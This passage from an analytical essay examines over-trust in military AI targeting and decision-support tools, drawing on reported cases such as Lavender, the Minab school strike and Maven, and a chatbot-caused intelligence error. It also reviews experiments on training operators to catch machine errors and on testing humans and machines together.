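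If 10% of 37,000 selections were wrong, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. A sample of 300 with 30 errors would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 3.4 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The uncertainty is larger than this because the published account does not explain how the reviewers established who was a militant. They may have relied on the same intelligence that Lavender used.

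Checking a target's sex would catch few of these errors. Suppose ten of every 100 selections were wrong and two of those ten were women. An officer who rejected the women would still approve eight wrong selections among the remaining 98. Reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours of work. At ten minutes each, the review would take almost 6,200 hours, and a force could find that time only by assigning more analysts or attacking fewer people.

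The Israeli military denied the central allegation that it used an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that an attack would comply with international law and the military's own directives. Outsiders cannot test either account without the targeting records.

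Even if the officers' account is accurate, it may not describe over-trust. The officers knew the reported error rate, but their commanders had apparently decided it was acceptable, and had set a pace that left no time to look for the errors. Training the reviewers would have changed little unless the army had also given them time and permission to reject targets.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026) recorded at least 157 people killed, most of them children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

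Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry described a series of small failures to Bloomberg, whose account also appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and the main American intelligence database still listed the school as an IRGC facility. Satellite images show a fence between the school and the compound in 2016, and also a football pitch and brightly painted walls by 2018.

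At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but the system the analyst used was not connected to the main database, so the note never reached the people who built the target list. Other evidence was easier to find. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* noted that Reuters located the school by searching Iranian business listings.

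The Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners entered the site into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and planning attacks, and it was among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff once needed hours to prepare such lists, but officials told Bloomberg that much of that work now took several minutes.

They also said that some staff at Central Command had relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for data quality, but said that users' understanding of a tool often comes to differ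 from what its contract specifies.

A unit could have tested the staff's belief with little effort by entering ten records that it knew were out of date and checking whether Maven flagged them. Testers could also have checked a random sample of 30 fixed sites in the database against current satellite images. If 10% of the records on fixed sites were wrong, the sample would have had a 96% chance of including at least one error. This check would have corrected the Minab record only if it was in the sample, but it could have warned commanders that they needed to check the rest.

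CNN's reporting complicates the claim of over-trust. Three sources told the network that the Pentagon's targeting platform warned that some Iranian records were outdated, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the attack on the school, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american* ("Behind the scenes of the American attack"), a Romanian account of the same report, adds that a senior officer had to approve any record with such a warning before it could be added to the target list.

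Both accounts could be true. Junior staff may have expected Maven to find contradictions between sources, while senior officers saw a simpler warning about the age of a record. But overriding a warning is not over-trust, and at that step the commanders would have done better to pay more attention to the software.

The warning may also have been too common to help. CNN's sources said many of the records on the target list were more than ten years old. If 600 of 1,000 targets carried the same warning, for example, a commander could not tell from it which of them had become a school, and rechecking all 600 at half an hour each would take 300 hours. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reported that analysts did recheck some records, starting with mobile targets and those most dangerous to American forces. This order made sense for protecting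 those forces, but it left fixed sites until last. A second ranking, by the likelihood that civilians were present, might have led analysts to check a site next to a football pitch sooner.

That work would normally have involved the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff, who map where civilians live and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of these teams, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, which Bloomberg's sources blamed on both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not required, and the officials could not say whether one would have revealed the mistake.

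The public record does not show that AI chose the school by itself. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people, and the outlet noted that the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, while the school was a fixed site already in its files. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) grouped the strike with an American attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and another American attack in 2021 that killed ten civilians. These cases show that US forces could make similar errors before Maven became central to their operations, but Maven may still have made this one more likely by letting planners assemble targets faster than anyone could verify them.

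### Changes after the strike

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. This account shows that the functions can work, but not how many bad records they miss.

Some staff wrongly expected the software to catch bad records before, and the new functions give them a better reason to expect it now. Suppose people used to catch 50 of every 100 bad records. If the software catches only 40, and people who have become less watchful catch six of the other 60, then 54 get through instead of 50. Users need to know the software's miss rate and which kinds of error it misses.

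The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes another proposal, which is to compare target records automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancies to a person. The comparison would be useful because the evidence would come from outside the military's databases. It would help little where public maps are poor, and an enemy could add false entries to them.

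In July 2026, Turse reported in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon had scrapped a civilian-harm records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining staff's work. Fewer people would then have to check more machine-written assessments, and they would have fewer past cases to compare them with.

The Pentagon has been slow to share what it learned. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, that leaders had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command also gave only a handful of officers access to the inquiry's interviews, even though they could have helped commanders who were still attacking Iran. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant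 to replace the third stage and needed more time because the failures went back years.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report circulated in the US military with the claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Four sources told CNN that the military began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found that its central claim came from a chatbot's mistake.

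Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the events CNN reported in September. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

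The second step added no evidence, but it removed signs that might have made a reader cautious, because officers were used to trusting reports in that format. The analyst may have trusted the chatbot too much. The officers who received the report apparently did not know that AI had helped write it. They were trusting an analyst and a familiar kind of document, so a course on questioning AI would have been of little use to them.

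The manifest was the obvious thing to check, and the analyst had information from it at the start. Few cargo ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so the finding needed stronger support than a routine one. If analysts had been required to attach the original source to every important claim, the next reader could have compared the claim with its source. Labeling AI-written passages would also have helped. The Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials said the government had no single standard for checking AI-produced information.

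Testing would have helped only if it covered this kind of task. A tester could give a chatbot several hundred manifests of known cargo, including harmless materials whose names resemble controlled ones, and count the false alarms. It is impossible to say whether anyone had tested the analyst's chatbot this way, because CNN could not determine whether it was a commercial or a government one. CNN also could not learn what the cargo was, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

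### Over-trust, bad data and haste

Official inquiries examined the Patriot, Vincennes and Gettysburg shootdowns and published their findings. The evidence for the other three incidents is weaker.

| | Official statements or public evidence | Anonymous sources |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Israel's military acknowledges a database that cross-references intelligence | The 10% error rate, the 20-second checks and the 37,000 names |
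| Minab | Satellite images show a school separated from the base, and missiles destroyed it | The note of 2019, the overridden warnings and the staff's expectations of Maven |
| Chinese ship | None | The whole account |

Several news outlets repeated the story of the ship, but all of them relied on CNN, so they don't corroborate it. Bloomberg and CNN each did their own reporting on Minab, although they may have shared some sources. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. UN investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider it a war crime, and that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". President Trump has suggested that nobody will ever be able to say what happened, but conceded that old intelligence may have played a part.

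To separate over-trust from other causes, it helps to ask what operators would have done if they had relied on the machine exactly as much as its tested performance justified. A Patriot crew who knew how often the software mistook aircraft for missiles might have waited, and the Tornado might have survived. The analyst who investigated the Chinese ship would probably have checked the manifest. The Vincennes crew would have trusted the altitude readings more. In Gaza, if the officers' account is right, the reviewers already knew the error rate, and only a decision by their commanders could have slowed the attacks.

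Minab is the hardest case to classify. The outdated record was bad data, regardless of whether anyone used Maven. Approving targets despite a warning was haste. Expecting Maven to catch the error was over-trust, but nobody has shown that anyone who handled the school's record expected this, or would otherwise have checked it. An official who took part in the inquiry told Bloomberg that the Americans had been confident in their intelligence, which suggests that they trusted the database at least as much as the AI. The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing who opened the record, what warnings they saw and how long they spent on it. By late October it had not released the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

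## Training people to question AI outputs

Even operators with the time and authority to question a machine need to know how to do it, and an order to "think critically" does not tell them. Instructors can teach six skills instead:

- knowing where testers have tried the system and where it fails
- reading a confidence score with the base rate in mind, meaning how common targets are
- tracing a claim to its source
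- counting independent sources instead of reports
- looking for evidence against the claim
- refusing to act on an output, or passing it to someone who can settle it

### The six skills applied to one output

Suppose a drone photographs a long vehicle beside a farm shed at dusk, and a decision-support system labels the vehicle a missile launcher. The system displays 95% confidence, lists four supporting reports and recommends an attack within the hour.

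The operator first compares the picture with the test conditions. Testers used only daylight images, so nobody knows how often the detector is wrong at dusk. Operators need such facts in plain words. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that an everyday user may not know what a benchmark score of 85% means, and suggests simple summaries of expected performance. "Untested at dusk, and sometimes mistakes farm trailers for launchers" would help this operator more than an accuracy figure.

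The 95% comes from a test in which half the objects were launchers. If only one vehicle in a hundred in this district is a launcher, about 16% of the detector's flags are correct, even in daylight. Nicholas Clark, a retired US Army colonel who taught statistics at West Point, argued in CTC Sentinel (2025) that analysts and commanders should learn Bayesian reasoning, which means starting from what they already know and adjusting for each new piece of evidence. He wrote that commanders who misunderstand probability ask analysts to quantify things nobody can quantify, or to adjust the data to fit a conclusion.

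The operator then opens the four reports. An analyst wrote one from the same detector's flag the day before. Another quotes that analyst, and a chatbot produced a third by summarising both. Only the fourth adds new information, an informant's description of a long military lorry entering the farm on Tuesday.

Finding a source can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that a language model helped 46 doctors raise their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, the share of correct advice that doctors adopted rose from 34% to 77%, but the share of wrong advice they resisted fell from 92% to 35%. The doctors judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have called it supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Operators therefore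 have to ask how a source could know what it reports, since the informant at the farm, for example, may be unable to tell a launcher from a crane.

The operator can weigh the reports using odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. The detector's flag gives odds of 95 to 495, or about 0.19. If the informant is five times as likely to report a military lorry when the farm has a launcher as when it does not, the informant's report multiplies the odds by five. An operator who mistook all four reports for independent ones would multiply by five four times.

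| Evidence counted | Odds | Chance of a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's flag | 0.19 | 16% |
| Flag and informant | 0.96 | 49% |
| Flag and four "independent" reports | 120 | 99% |

The multiplier is a guess, and operators will seldom have a better one, but the counting mistake affects the result more than the guess does. With a multiplier of three, the informant would raise the chance to 37%, and the miscounted reports would raise it to 94%.

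People who look only for evidence that supports a claim usually find some. Clark gives the example of a Google AI tool that said the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cat" contains every letter of the alphabet. Anyone who checks for letters that are present will find 24 that fit the claim, while looking for a missing letter soon reveals that there is no "d" or "g". At the farm, the operator asks what else the vehicle could be and what evidence there would be if it were. A picture from before the war shows a similar vehicle in the same place, loaded with irrigation pipes. If such a picture is ten times as likely when the vehicle is a trailer as when it is a launcher, the chance that it is a launcher falls from 49% to about 9%.

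An operator who doubts an AI output and refuses to confirm it should give the reasons and say what would change the decision: "Not confirmed. The system is untested at dusk, there is one independent report, and an older picture shows a pipe trailer. Request a daylight image before any attack." Trainees should practise saying this to an instructor who plays an impatient commander.

### Five ways to teach doubt

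Courses use different methods to teach these skills, and each method is meant to change something different.

| Method | What trainees do | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture on automation bias | Hear how people follow wrong advice and miss what a machine missed | Awareness of their own tendencies |
| General AI literacy | Learn how models work and how they commonly fail | Expectations of AI in general |
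| System-specific instruction | Study the test results of the system they will use | Knowledge of which outputs to doubt |
| Practice with planted errors | Use the system while instructors make it fail | The habit of checking |
| Feedback on reliance | See how much wrong advice they followed and how much right advice they rejected | The balance between following and overruling |

A lecture is cheap and remains valid after a software update, but it does not teach operators which outputs are likely to be wrong. It could lead operators who overrule the system too rarely to overrule it too often. System-specific instruction can improve their judgement if testers have found the system's faults and an update has not replaced them with others.

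### Warning people and explaining the bias to them

Skitka's experiment with one-person and two-person crews also compared three kinds of instruction. As before, all the students knew that their automated aid could fail. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told a second group that they must. The third group also had to check, but the researchers explained to this group how people over-rely on automation, the two kinds of error that result and how to avoid them.

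The aid then gave six wrong instructions. Students who could check followed an average of 3.84 of them, students who had to check followed 3.31, and students who had heard the explanation followed 2.59. Only the explanation produced a statistically reliable improvement, reducing the number of wrong instructions followed by about a third. For half the crews, the researchers also put the word "Verify" beside every instruction, right or wrong. The word could not help anyone tell right instructions from wrong ones, and it had no effect.

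None of the three kinds of instruction helped students catch more of the events that the aid did not announce. Attention may explain the difference. An instruction on the screen gives students a definite moment to check, but to catch an unannounced event they have to watch the gauges constantly while doing everything else.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, was more pessimistic, concluding that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. Skitka's results fit the first conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the best-instructed students followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions, but they do not show that training is useless.

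### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Psychologists in Berlin have tested a stronger method in a series of experiments in which engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and displayed a diagnosis, which students could check by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only some of them saw it fail early on.

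Bahner, Hüper and Manzey showed some of their 24 trainees wrong diagnoses from a diagnostic aid. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports that these trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard a warning. But the trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

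Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then tested the opposite error, in which the aid misses a fault. In training, half of their students saw the aid miss two of ten faults, while the other half only heard a warning. In the main session, the aid announced nine faults correctly but missed the tenth. Among students who had only heard a warning, 80% also missed it, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the difference almost disappeared (22% and 18%). The students who had only heard a warning had apparently learned from one failure what the others had learned in training.

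At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students followed it, even though both groups had by then seen the aid miss faults. Previous practice with missed faults made almost no difference. Only 23 students completed this experiment, so the percentages are rough, but they fit the earlier finding that practice with one kind of failure protects mainly against that kind. An instructor preparing analysts for a launcher detector would therefore need to plant both launchers that the detector misses and buses that it wrongly flags.

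A larger experiment supports using planted errors to help people resist wrong advice. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), had 88 students learn to diagnose faults by hand and pass a test before they used the aid. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. All the students then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a final wrong one. Two of the 44 students who saw the early error followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44. The number of correct diagnoses before the final error made no significant difference, although groups of 22 were too small to rule out an effect.

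Students who check can still miss an error. In another of the group's experiments, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 18 people followed a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading needed to expose it. Students who caught the error spent longer on each contradictory reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual and seem to have looked without taking in what they saw. An analyst who did the same would appear careful in a log of the images they opened. Instructors could ask trainees to say what they expect to see before they open an image, and what they saw afterwards, though these experiments did not test that remedy.

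The 2012 paper also includes the experiment with 88 students. Someone who counted papers would count that result twice.

### Trials of AI literacy with doctors and students

Medical researchers have run the most informative recent trials, because they can give people realistic cases with known answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six invented patients. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice for three of the patients.

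Doctors given error-free chatbot advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower on average. Roughly 70% of the doctors consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

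In the trial, wrong AI advice still misled some doctors after 20 hours of training. Every doctor had taken the training, so the trial does not show whether it helped. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to training or no training, then give some doctors in each group wrong advice.

A follow-up trial tested whether help at the moment of decision could add to the benefit of training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reported on 72 doctors with AI training, who again saw wrong advice on three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a rating and a coloured traffic light for each piece of advice. The researchers derived the ratings and lights from three other language models. The doctors who saw these aids scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9 points.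 The trial did not test the benchmark figure and the traffic light separately. Unlike the word "Verify", the light could differ between right and wrong advice. But it is another machine output, and if all the models shared an error, a green light could make a doctor more confident in the wrong advice.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a shorter course, a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then had them diagnose a case before and after consulting a chatbot. With the chatbot, 65 students improved and 26 got worse. Both groups reported being influenced more by the chatbot than did students whose accuracy did not change, so they apparently noticed its influence without knowing whether it had helped. Every student heard the lecture, so this study cannot measure the lecture's effect either.

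Evidence from other students is also divided. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reported that an AI-literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a chatbot in a science task. It cites a 2025 paper titled *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. Both findings could be right, since students may become more deliberate about when they use a chatbot without getting better at spotting its mistakes. A force that buys a literacy course should ask which of these two skills the seller has measured.

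One simple habit is to make a judgement before seeing the machine's. Doctors who saw an AI's suggestion first became more likely to defer to it, a researcher named Xu said in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical article, recommends teaching this habit along with practice on planted errors, structured searches for contradictions, and a pause whenever the AI disagrees with the evidence at the bedside. An analyst could likewise label a vehicle before seeing the software's label. The habit gives only partial protection. In drone strikes simulated by Holbrook and colleagues, people always answered first but still changed most of their answers when a robot disagreed at random.

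### Whether trainees also reject good advice

A course can reduce over-trust only by making people reject all AI advice more often, right or wrong. An examiner who looks only at how they respond to wrong advice would mistake this for better judgement.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received AI advice through different displays. The advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants overruled it in 30.5% of trials, and in about two-thirds of those cases it had been right. They relied on it appropriately in 63.9% of trials, so they would have done better by always following it. Richer displays changed how often people followed the advice but did not help them tell right advice from wrong. A poorly designed training course could likewise change how often operators follow an AI's advice without helping them judge when it is right.

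The error rates from Skitka's crews and the Berlin students cover wrong advice and missed faults, but not right advice that people rejected. Reichenbach and colleagues measured trust, which fell sharply after an early error. It recovered slowly while the aid worked correctly but stayed below the trust of students who had seen no error. Lower trust is harmless if it only makes people check the aid's advice. None of the trials described here showed that training reduced one kind of error without increasing the other, which is the result a force most needs.

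Feedback on a trainee's own decisions could help because it shows both rates, but it requires many cases. If a trainee follows three of ten planted errors, their true rate of following errors could plausibly be between 7% and 65%. With 30 of 100, the range narrows to about 21–40%. Instructors can collect that many cases over several weeks, or report results for a whole crew.

### How long the effects last

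The experiments by Skitka and the Berlin group tested people on the same day as the lesson or the planted error. Reichenbach and colleagues followed some students through two hours and 20 correct diagnoses. Those who had seen the early error still checked 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. This suggests that the effect of a memorable failure lasts through a short run of good performance, but it does not show what happens after six months in which a system is almost always right.

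So no experiment supports choosing a yearly refresher over a monthly one. A force could measure the decline instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions proposals for "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff rely too heavily on AI. A commander might plant one known error among every few hundred outputs and order a refresher when the share of planted errors that operators catch falls below an agreed level. Each drill would also give operators practice. In a live targeting system, a second team would have to remove every planted error before anyone could act on it, so running most drills on recorded data would be safer.

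Operators also need to keep the skills to judge without the machine. Manzey and colleagues had students work by hand, then with an aid, then by hand again. Students whose aid had only advised them became better at controlling the spacecraft's systems manually. Those whose aid had carried out the repairs did not, though they kept their ability to diagnose faults. An analyst who has not searched an image unaided for a year may doubt a detector's answer but be unable to come up with a better one, so refresher training should include work with the software switched off.

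### Courses in using AI and courses in doubting it

American military education has concentrated on helping people use AI. By 2021 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's lead office for AI, had divided the workforce into six groups: those who lead, drive, create, facilitate, embed or employ AI. Most defence employees were in the "employ" group. According to Chapa, the centre wanted them to understand basic concepts, recognise possible uses, interpret AI outputs to inform decisions and show proficiency with AI applications, but it offered no specifics.

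To fill the gap quickly, Chapa recommended buying licences for the online courses that technology companies used to train their own staff. The Air Force was already trying this through its Digital University programme, and its AI partnership with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was developing a course for people who would use AI. Off-the-shelf courses can teach general AI literacy to a large workforce, but not the faults of a particular military detector.

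Clark created a data-literacy curriculum in 2021 while teaching at West Point. According to his biography in CTC Sentinel, it is the most widely adopted such programme in the Army. But Clark wrote in 2025 that basic skills in analysing data were largely missing from military curricula. The programme's wide adoption also doesn't show whether soldiers who take it catch more errors.

The Pentagon may find it hard to make this training much better soon. Its Responsible AI office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's CSET told the outlet that the shortage could make it harder to build AI literacy across the force, and that service members need to recognise when not to delegate a decision to a machine.

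A course in using AI can increase over-trust if every demonstration works. Reichenbach's students first practised with an aid that was always right. They began the main session with fairly high trust in it, and those who saw no early error came to trust it more as it kept making correct diagnoses. The Patriot crews' routine drills had a similar weakness.

Chapa's history of instrument flying suggests a better approach. By 1932 airline pilots had to pass a rigid check flight to get a licence. Colonel Joe Duckworth, who had long experience of civilian flying, brought similar methods to the Army Air Corps, and by 1943 every student in basic flight training had to pass an instrument check. Examiners watched how pilots used the dials, whereas a certificate for finishing an online course gives no evidence of how someone uses AI outputs.

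An equivalent examination for AI might use 40 outputs, ten of them wrong in ways that testers have found in the real system. To pass, a trainee would have to catch at least eight of the ten errors and reject no more than six of the 30 correct outputs. Someone who usually catches half of all errors would have about a 5% chance of catching at least eight, while someone who usually catches 90% would have a 93% chance. A trainee who rejected everything would catch all ten errors but fail for rejecting the correct outputs, so the examination would show whether a course had taught trainees to recognize errors or only to be suspicious.

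### Is training just a way of telling people to be careful?

Critics can reasonably object that much training amounts to a warning. The experiments suggest that warnings do little, so a force that responds to an accident with a presentation on vigilance should not expect much improvement. Ordering Skitka's students to check did not reliably help them. The Berlin students had all heard that their aid might fail, but 80% of those who had never seen it miss a fault still overlooked the first one it missed.

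Practice with planted errors is more specific. It teaches people what a failure looks like, which reading reveals it, and how it feels to overrule a machine correctly. The evidence for this method is better, although it comes mostly from small groups of engineering students using a simulated spacecraft.

Training also addresses only part of the problem. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, traced over-reliance to system design and organisations as well as to users. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that people often hand work to AI for convenience, so requiring them to work without it goes against their incentives. If commanders reward analysts for approving more targets, the analysts will have a reason to ignore their training.

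### Do sceptical crews work more slowly?

Commanders may still fear that operators who question AI outputs will take too long to decide. The experiments are somewhat reassuring. In Reichenbach's experiment, students checked more readings after seeing an early error but did not take significantly longer to decide. Manzey and colleagues found that the students who caught a wrong diagnosis worked as fast as the others while the aid was right and slowed down when the readings contradicted it, which is when commanders should want them to take more time.

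However, these students could open any reading with a click, while an analyst may have to wait hours for another satellite image. Specific training saves time by showing analysts which outputs most need a thorough check. Suppose a shift has 100 outputs to review, a quick look takes one minute and a thorough check takes ten. Checking everything thoroughly would take 1,000 minutes. If analysts know that the system is unreliable at dusk, and ten of the outputs are based on images taken then, they can check those ten thoroughly and look quickly at the rest in 190 minutes. They will miss some errors in the other 90, and how many depends on how well testing has identified the conditions in which the system is unreliable.

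Sometimes operators do not have time for even a quick check. A Patriot crew may have about a minute to decide, so it has to learn the most likely false alarms in training. In planned attacks on fixed sites, the force itself often chooses to leave little time. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). If a force teaches its operators to check outputs but sets a pace that leaves no time to do so, they will make the same errors as before, even though they know they should check.

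## Testing the operator and the machine together

A detector and its operators can each pass their own tests and still do badly together. Suppose a detector is wrong about 50 of 1,000 images, and an analyst working without it is wrong about 100. If the analyst's errors include all 50 of the detector's, because both struggle with the same images taken at dusk, the analyst can't correct any of them. If the errors don't overlap at all, the analyst could in principle correct every one. Separate tests would give the same two scores in both cases. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) treats this overlap, the correlation between human and machine errors, as something to measure in its own right.

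People also work differently when a machine helps them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. A buyer who chose the AI with the higher test score would have got worse decisions.

### When a human check adds almost nothing

Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the operator catches, and w the share of its correct outputs that the operator wrongly overrules. If every caught error becomes a right decision and every wrongly overruled output becomes a wrong one, then:

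joint error = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Suppose a machine errs in 5% of cases, and its operator catches 40% of those errors but overrules 2% of correct outputs. The errors the operator misses make up 3% of all cases and the operator's own mistakes another 1.9%, so the joint error rate is 4.9%. In 10,000 outputs, the operator corrects 200 errors and adds 190, so checking every output prevents only ten errors overall.

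| | Machine errors caught | Correct outputs overruled | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | – | – | 5.0% |
| Operator in the example | 40% | 2% | 4.9% |
| Catch rate doubles | 80% | 2% | 2.9% |
| Both rates double | 80% | 4% | 4.8% |
| Operator overrules at random | 2% | 2% | 6.8% |

Doubling the catch rate cuts the joint error rate to 2.9%, but only if the operator has become better at recognising errors. An operator who has only become more suspicious may also double the rate at which they reject correct outputs, which would remove almost all of the gain.

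The operator's check lowers the joint error only if c / w is greater than (1 − e) / e. For a machine that errs 5% of the time, the operator has to be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one. The operator in the example is 20 times as likely. If developers cut the machine's error rate to 2% and the operator's habits stay the same, the required ratio rises to 49 and the joint error is about 3.2%, which is higher than the machine's error rate without the operator.

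This arithmetic counts all errors equally. If the 200 corrected errors would have been attacks on civilians and the 190 new ones only cause delays, the check is well worth having. Testers should therefore report the two kinds of error separately, along with the total.

### Running a joint trial

A joint trial tests the person alone, the machine alone, and both together on similar cases. Researchers often leave out the machine alone, so they can miss cases where the two together do better than the person but worse than the machine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and only 171 of those results included a measurement of the AI alone. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. But where researchers had also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than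 the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations.

The same researchers found a similar pattern for older, mostly non-generative AI in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). Combining the two improved performance when the person was better than the AI and reduced it when the AI was better. In one case that *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%.

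These findings don't settle what will happen with a particular military system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 review found no overall gain or loss in its studies from 2022 and 2023. In the 2026 review, AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human audits were small. Results also varied widely between experiments, so a force has good reason to run its own.

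A useful trial needs operators from the units that will use the system, working at the pace they would face in service, with bursts of activity and long dull stretches. Half the crews should start with the machine and half without, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

A joint test also needs planted errors. At an error rate of 5%, operators would have to work through about 2,000 outputs to encounter 100 natural errors. Planting errors saves time, but if a quarter of the outputs are wrong, operators will become warier than they would be in service. The safest compromise is probably to spread the planted errors thinly over many shifts. They should be copies of mistakes the system made in earlier tests, because invented ones may be too easy to spot.

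Planting errors in a test can reveal harm that would not show up in ordinary cases. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. The effect was smaller for more experienced radiologists, but it was still present.

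For each output, testers should record:

- the machine's answer, the operator's decision and the ground truth
- how long the operator took and what evidence the operator opened
- the operator's workload and confidence
- what happened after a refusal, including whether a superior reversed it

They can use these records to calculate c and w for each operating condition and each group of people in the images. They would need about 1,350 independent decisions in each condition to have an 80% chance of telling a joint error rate of 2.9% from a machine error rate of 5%. Telling 4.9% from 5% would take about 740,000. No force will run a trial that large, and none needs to, because if several thousand decisions show no difference, any reduction in total errors is probably small.

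### What the Pentagon asks of testers

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems lists 13 aspects of how people and systems work together. It calls on testers to check whether operators can predict what a system will do and whether the display stays understandable when the workload spikes. It also calls for measuring how the system's explanations affect decisions and the mission, and for measuring operators' awareness of the situation without relying only on what they report.

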